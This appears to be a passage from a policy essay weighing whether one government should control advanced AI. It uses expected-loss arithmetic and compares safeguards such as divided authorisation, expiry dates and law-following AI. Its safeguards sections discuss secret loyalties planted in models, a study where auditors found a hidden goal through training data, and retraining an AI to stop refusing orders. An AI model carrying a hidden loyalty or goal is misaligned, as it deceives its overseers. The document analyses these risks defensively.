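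Trump's plans could also make it harder to share control with allies. On 20 November he said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, and announced penalties for those that tried. Forethought's coalition would rely on having half its computing power outside the United States. If Trump enforces his ban, the allies would have to build those data centres themselves, and would still need American permission to buy many of the chips.

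## When the danger outweighs the benefit

People who disagree about control by one government often fear the same disasters, but differ over how likely each one is and how much government control would change the odds. In Forethought's note on a single Western project, Hadshar and Davidson ask whether it is better for the United States to be more likely to beat China but also more likely to become a dictatorship, or less likely to do either. They call such trade-offs really hard and don't answer the question. Rough numbers can't settle it, but they help people see which of their disagreements affect the decision.

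### A rule for comparing the choices

Suppose a country faces three possible disasters. The holder of the technology may abuse its control to harm foreigners or its own citizens, or to stage a coup. A worse rival may come to dominate. An accident, misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous abilities may cause a catastrophe. Call the losses from these disasters G, R and X respectively.

To avoid counting one disaster twice, we assume that either catastrophe or abuse may happen, but not both. If a dictator seizes the state and his AI then kills everyone, that counts only as a catastrophe.

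Let *g* be the amount by which accepting control raises the probability of abuse, and let *r* and *x* be the amounts by which it lowers the probabilities of rival dominance and catastrophe. B is any added benefit. Accepting is better than refusing only if

*g* × G < *r* × R + *x* × X + B.

B covers only what people gain because the government has control. If private companies would find the same cures just as fast, the cures don't count toward B. If government control would delay them, B is negative. Either *r* or *x* can be negative too, for example if a national project provokes a rival into moving faster.

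Even if a government declines control, a company's chief executive could abuse the technology to seize power. Forethought's note on world government argues that a company is less likely than a state project to end up ruling the world. The company's government has far more force and can monitor it or take it over, whereas nobody within the country has that power over the government. But if a company did succeed, its AI might obey only the chief executive, and company boards aren't designed to govern a population.

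### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Every loss is 100, and the benefits are the same either way.

| Disaster | Chance if the country refuses | Chance if it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of control | 3% | 10% |
| Dominance by a worse rival | 8% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 15% | 13% |
| Any of the three | 26% | 28% |

A 1 per cent chance of losing 100 counts as 1 point of expected loss. Accepting government control adds 7 points from abuse and removes 5, of which 3 are from rival dominance and 2 from catastrophe, so the country should refuse. The gains and losses would be equal if the chance of abuse under government control were 8 per cent instead of 10.

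Suppose a single project would use its lead to do more safety work, so that accepting cuts the chance of catastrophe to 10 per cent. Accepting then removes 8 percentage points of risk and still adds 7, so the country should accept. Two people who agree about the danger of tyranny can therefore reach opposite conclusions if only one of them expects the project to use its lead for safety work.

The size of the losses also matters. In the original example, accepting becomes the better choice if G is below about 71. G might be that low if people could recover from the abuse.

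The United States did not use its atomic monopoly to dominate the world, which is a reason to think domination abroad is less likely. South Korea's martial law failed partly because soldiers were reluctant to enforce it, which is a reason to think abuse at home would be more likely if machines replaced soldiers. Chinese AI companies are only months behind, so control by Washington may do little to change China's chance of dominating.

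### Control belongs to an office

Whoever takes office next inherits control of the technology, as Hitler inherited control of German radio. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written after the November 2026 midterms, similarly warns Congress to plan for misuse of the power to shut down AI models by "whoever is sitting in the Oval Office".

Suppose the present leader is trustworthy, but each year there is a 1 per cent chance that an abusive successor takes over. The chance that this happens at least once is about 4 per cent over a four-year presidential term, 5 per cent over five years, and 26 per cent over 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰).

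At that rate, the chance of abuse passes the 8 per cent break-even point after a little more than eight years. So the country in the first example could be right to accept control for five years but wrong to accept it for thirty, if five years is long enough to gain the promised protection from rivals and accidents. The real yearly chance would change over time, and it might rise, because an office with so much power would attract people who wanted to abuse it.

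An abusive successor does less harm if people can still remove him. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who calls a terrible period a "dark age" if humanity still has all its chances of success once the period ends. Ord reserves "existential catastrophe" for an outcome that destroys most of humanity's potential. G should therefore differ between a tyrant who loses the next election and one whose machines keep him in power forever.

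### The value of a choice that people can undo

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that government control would cut the risk of catastrophe to 10 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that it would cut it only to 13 per cent. Accepting government control gains 1 point in the first case and loses 2 in the second, an average gain of 0.4 points. A country that had to decide today, once and for all, should accept.

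But suppose two years of research would show which case is true. The country could then wait and accept only in the good case, for an average gain of 0.8 points. Waiting would be better as long as the delay reduced that gain by less than 0.4 points. A trial period could be better still, because the country would get the benefits at once and could withdraw if control turned out badly. By then, however, the government might be powerful enough to refuse to end the trial.

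On Econlib, Caplan concludes from the history of totalitarianism that "moderation and inaction are underrated". He argues that many countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century gradually grew rich, while many that waged total war on it stopped growing or starved. But a country that refuses to act can't always make up for it later. A rival may gain a lead that nobody can close, and people may die before a cure arrives.

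### Shared control as the alternative

Giving one government control may be better than refusing it, but still worse than giving control to a group of governments. The next table uses the same example, in which one government cuts the chance of catastrophe to 10 per cent. It is based on the assumption that several governments would restrain one another but decide more slowly and leak more secrets.

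| Disaster | Refuse | One government | Several governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of control | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| Dominance by a worse rival | 8% | 5% | 6% |
| Catastrophe | 15% | 10% | 13% |
| Any of the three | 26% | 25% | 24% |

Compared with shared control, control by one government adds 5 points of danger from abuse and removes only 4 points of other dangers. The country should therefore prefer shared control, if it can get it.

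Negotiations may fail, as they did in 1946. Suppose the talks have a 30 per cent chance of success, and the country can still choose control by one government if they fail. The expected loss is then 24.7 points, against 25 for accepting such control at once. Trying the talks first is worthwhile if the delay adds less than 0.3 points to that loss.

Abuse by a group of governments could also be worse than abuse by one. In the table's example, shared control loses its advantage if abuse by the group is more than 20 per cent worse. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people could not "vote with their feet" against a world government because they would have nowhere to go. The essay *Singleton* accepts that a single world government would reduce the danger of nuclear war and make it possible to regulate risky technologies, but it counts a stable worldwide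 tyranny as an existential risk in itself. These objections apply more strongly to a worldwide authority than to a coalition that leaves out other powerful countries.

### What safeguards can change

Most safeguards lower the chance of abuse, but they can raise the chance of another disaster.

| Safeguard | Chance it lowers | Chance it may raise |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Abuse | Catastrophe, through racing and theft |
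| Expiry dates | Abuse | Rival dominance, if control ends during a crisis |
| Divided authorisation | Abuse | Rival dominance, if decisions take too long |
| Records open to legislators and courts | Abuse and catastrophe | Rival dominance, through leaks |
| Allied inspection | Abuse, especially of foreigners | Rival dominance, through spying |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Abuse | Rival dominance, if the AI wrongly refuses in a war |

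A safeguard affects the choice only if it works better under one option than the other. A rule that made abuse 2 percentage points less likely no matter who held the technology would be worth having, but it would not be a reason to accept control by one government.

In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's systems can't spread to every weapon. But the suppliers may not be fully independent, because they could all use the same AI project to design their products. An official with power over all of them could also restrict them together. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government's restrictions of June 2026 made two leading American models unavailable worldwide for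 18 days.

Expiry dates limit how long a bad successor could use the technology. They work best when control ends automatically unless the legislature votes to extend it. The section of the Patriot Act behind the bulk collection of phone records had such a date, but Congress renewed it several times while the public knew little about how the government was using it. After Snowden's leak made the programme public, the next expiry date, in June 2015, forced Congress to vote on it openly. A government with an obedient robot army could ignore the date, so expiry should also cut off something the government needs to use the technology, such as electronic keys that other countries hold.

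Under divided authorisation, no one person can give a dangerous order alone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose designing military command so that no individual controls enough AI systems to stage a coup. Orders would either go through several officers or need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judge able to veto them.

Suppose three officials must approve any use of armed machines at home, and each has a 20 per cent chance of approving an unlawful order. If they decide independently, all three approve 0.8 per cent of the time. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the president has filled all three posts with people who would approve anything, the figure rises to about 11 per cent. Keeping the officials independent therefore reduces the risk much more than adding a fourth would. For a single national AI project, Forethought suggests requiring the legislature's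 approval to appoint or dismiss the top officials.

The same principle applies to the people who build the AI. One team could write the rules for the model's behaviour, another could prepare the training data and a third could train the model, so that nobody working alone could plant a secret loyalty in it. Right after training, the developers could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights and store it in several places. Anyone could later check the model against it to see whether someone had altered the weights. These measures have to bind the chief executive too, and they fail if members of different teams conspire or if AI controlled by one person replaces all the teams.

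Legislators and courts need to know what the systems can do, who uses them and for what. Forethought proposes sharing this information with several members of each major party, protecting whistleblowers, and setting up AI systems to alert independent people if anyone asks for help with a coup. Auditors need to see how developers trained a model. When researchers gave a model a hidden goal, teams that could examine its training data found the goal, but a team that could only question the model did not. Davidson and his colleagues also propose having testers try to plant a secret loyalty under realistic conditions, to find out whether the other defences work.

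Some of these measures might pass despite President Trump's opposition to binding rules. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that whistleblower protections and mandatory reporting of AI incidents to Congress could win the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. But Congress can learn about an abuse and still be unable to discuss it, as happened with the phone records. Courts can also be slow. The Cato Institute wants the government to have to justify any shutdown of a model to a judge, but admits that strict protection for free speech would slow the response to a real emergency.

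Allied inspectors could help people who have no vote in the country that holds the technology by checking that the holder was not secretly training a more powerful model or preparing to use it against them. But inspectors can check chips and data centres much more easily than the software in a weapon, and the holder could expel them. An expulsion would at least warn the allies, but the warning would help only if they could still respond, such as by stopping the supply of parts for chips. Allies that depended on the holder for their defence might prefer to say nothing.

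### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law should require AI agents in high-stakes jobs to refuse illegal orders. The paper defines an AI agent as a system that can do anything a person can do at a computer, and do it as well as a human expert. A law-following agent would be loyal to the people it worked for, but only within the law, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. The paper calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". A government staffed by henchmen would be more prone to tyranny, because they might follow unlawful orders much more readily than civil servants do.

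The proposal extends an old legal principle. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the law of agency assumes a person who acts for someone else still has their own duty to obey the law. Legal scholars used to imagine that programmers would have to translate a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI can already read laws with some reliability, and future AI agents could keep track of changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases.

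Some scholars would place legal duties on the AI itself because punishment after the fact works badly when the wrongdoer is a government. Legal immunity often protects both the state and its officials. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), two of these scholars, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, add that before giving an AI agent government power, officials should verify that it will obey the law even when told to break it.

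The law may not forbid every harmful use of AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an action can be harmless when a person does it but harmful when AI does it at enormous speed or scale. Many laws also depend on the offender's intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. Forethought notes that building a secret loyalty into an AI system may not be illegal, so AI would need a separate instruction to refuse to help with it. Legislators would also have to decide which systems have a duty to follow the law, although researchers still disagree about what counts as an AI agent, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

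A ruler may also change the law first, so that later orders are legal. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The police had already arrested many Communist members, and Nazi stormtroopers crowded the building during the vote. An AI official that checked only whether a decree had legal force would have carried out the decrees that followed. It would be better to instruct such an official to refuse any order to stop a legislature from meeting or an election from taking place, even if the latest decree allowed it.

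A government that has the weights could also train the AI not to refuse orders, and someone might trick it into obeying them. Monitors in an office could notice a suspicious pattern over many requests, but a single obeyed order in an army could cause a catastrophe. Forethought therefore wants armed forces to wait until AI is far more robust before using it. Refusals are most useful when retraining the AI requires more than one person's approval.

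### Safeguards that the holder can remove

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that a leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of these protections, but argue that he couldn't remove all of them alone. A government can't rewrite its contract with a supplier without the supplier's consent, and other powerful people would resist losing their access to information. Some leaders might seize power only if it were easy, so even removable safeguards could prevent many coups. And since nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful people have a reason to support protections now.

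The last reply becomes weaker as it becomes clearer who will control the technology. A president who expects to control it next year has much less reason to limit it than one who fears that an opponent will control it. Safeguards are therefore easier to adopt before anyone has a clear lead, and they are more likely to last if they cause little delay or inconvenience.

Suppose that, in the original example, the safeguards would cut the chance of abuse under government control from 10 per cent to 6 and change nothing else. If they are certain to last, the country should accept, because 6 is below the break-even point of 8. If there is an even chance that the government removes them, the average chance of abuse is 8 per cent and the country gains nothing by accepting, so the safeguards justify acceptance only if they are more likely than not to survive.

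### Objections to such sums

The probabilities are guesses, because there are no past superintelligences to base them on. 80,000 Hours thinks Caplan's 5 per cent chance of a lasting totalitarian world government is much too high, but it is judging the chance of a tyranny that never ends, while Caplan meant one that lasts at least a thousand years. According to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". His figure can't be used in the formula because it doesn't separate tyranny from misalignment or victory by a rival.

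The best reply comes from Caplan himself, who writes in a 2016 Econlib post that people can imagine disasters following from industrialisation, population growth or immigration, but that this is no reason to act, because "Probabilities are essential." Someone who won't estimate the chance of abuse still has to accept or reject control by one government, and so acts as if that chance were above or below the break-even point.

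Ranges are more honest than single figures. If accepting might add 4 to 12 points of risk from abuse and remove 3 to 9 points of risk from other dangers, the sum doesn't decide the matter, and the country should lean towards whichever choice it can more easily undo. As Compton's warning about German bombs showed, people who want the project should not be the only ones supplying the numbers.

Others object that the losses have no common measure, though economists sometimes use money. On Econlib, Caplan valued a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of seven billion people at $70 billion, which is 7,000 expected deaths at $10 million each. A reader replied that the end of civilisation would also prevent a future that might last billions of years. Counting that future makes X enormous, and perhaps G as well, since a permanent tyranny could ruin it.

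The comparison requires only a rough idea of how bad the disasters are relative to each other. In the original example, with G and R equal, accepting is better only if a catastrophe is more than twice as bad as abuse. Many people could judge that without putting a value on either. If someone thinks a catastrophe is thousands of times worse, the decision depends almost entirely on whether government control makes a catastrophe less likely, and that effect may be the hardest of the numbers to estimate. Someone who can't rank the disasters at all can still reject an option that makes every one of them more likely.

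The objection from rights is that some acts are wrong even when they produce a better outcome overall. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick treated rights as limits on what anyone may do, not as goals to weigh against other goals. On this view, a government may not put its whole population under surveillance to lower the chance of a catastrophe, even if the benefits would outweigh the harms. People in other countries may also object that they never agreed to bear a greater risk of domination to make someone else safer.

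People who hold this view can first rule out every plan that requires violating rights, then compare the rest. Nozick himself left open whether rights still hold when respecting them would lead to a moral catastrophe. It is harder to say whether rights rule out a plan that only makes a violation more likely. Every police force creates some chance of abuse, but few people conclude that countries must do without police. Refusing government control also exposes people to dangers they never agreed to, such as conquest by a rival, so those who want to protect rights must still decide how much risk of a violation is too much.
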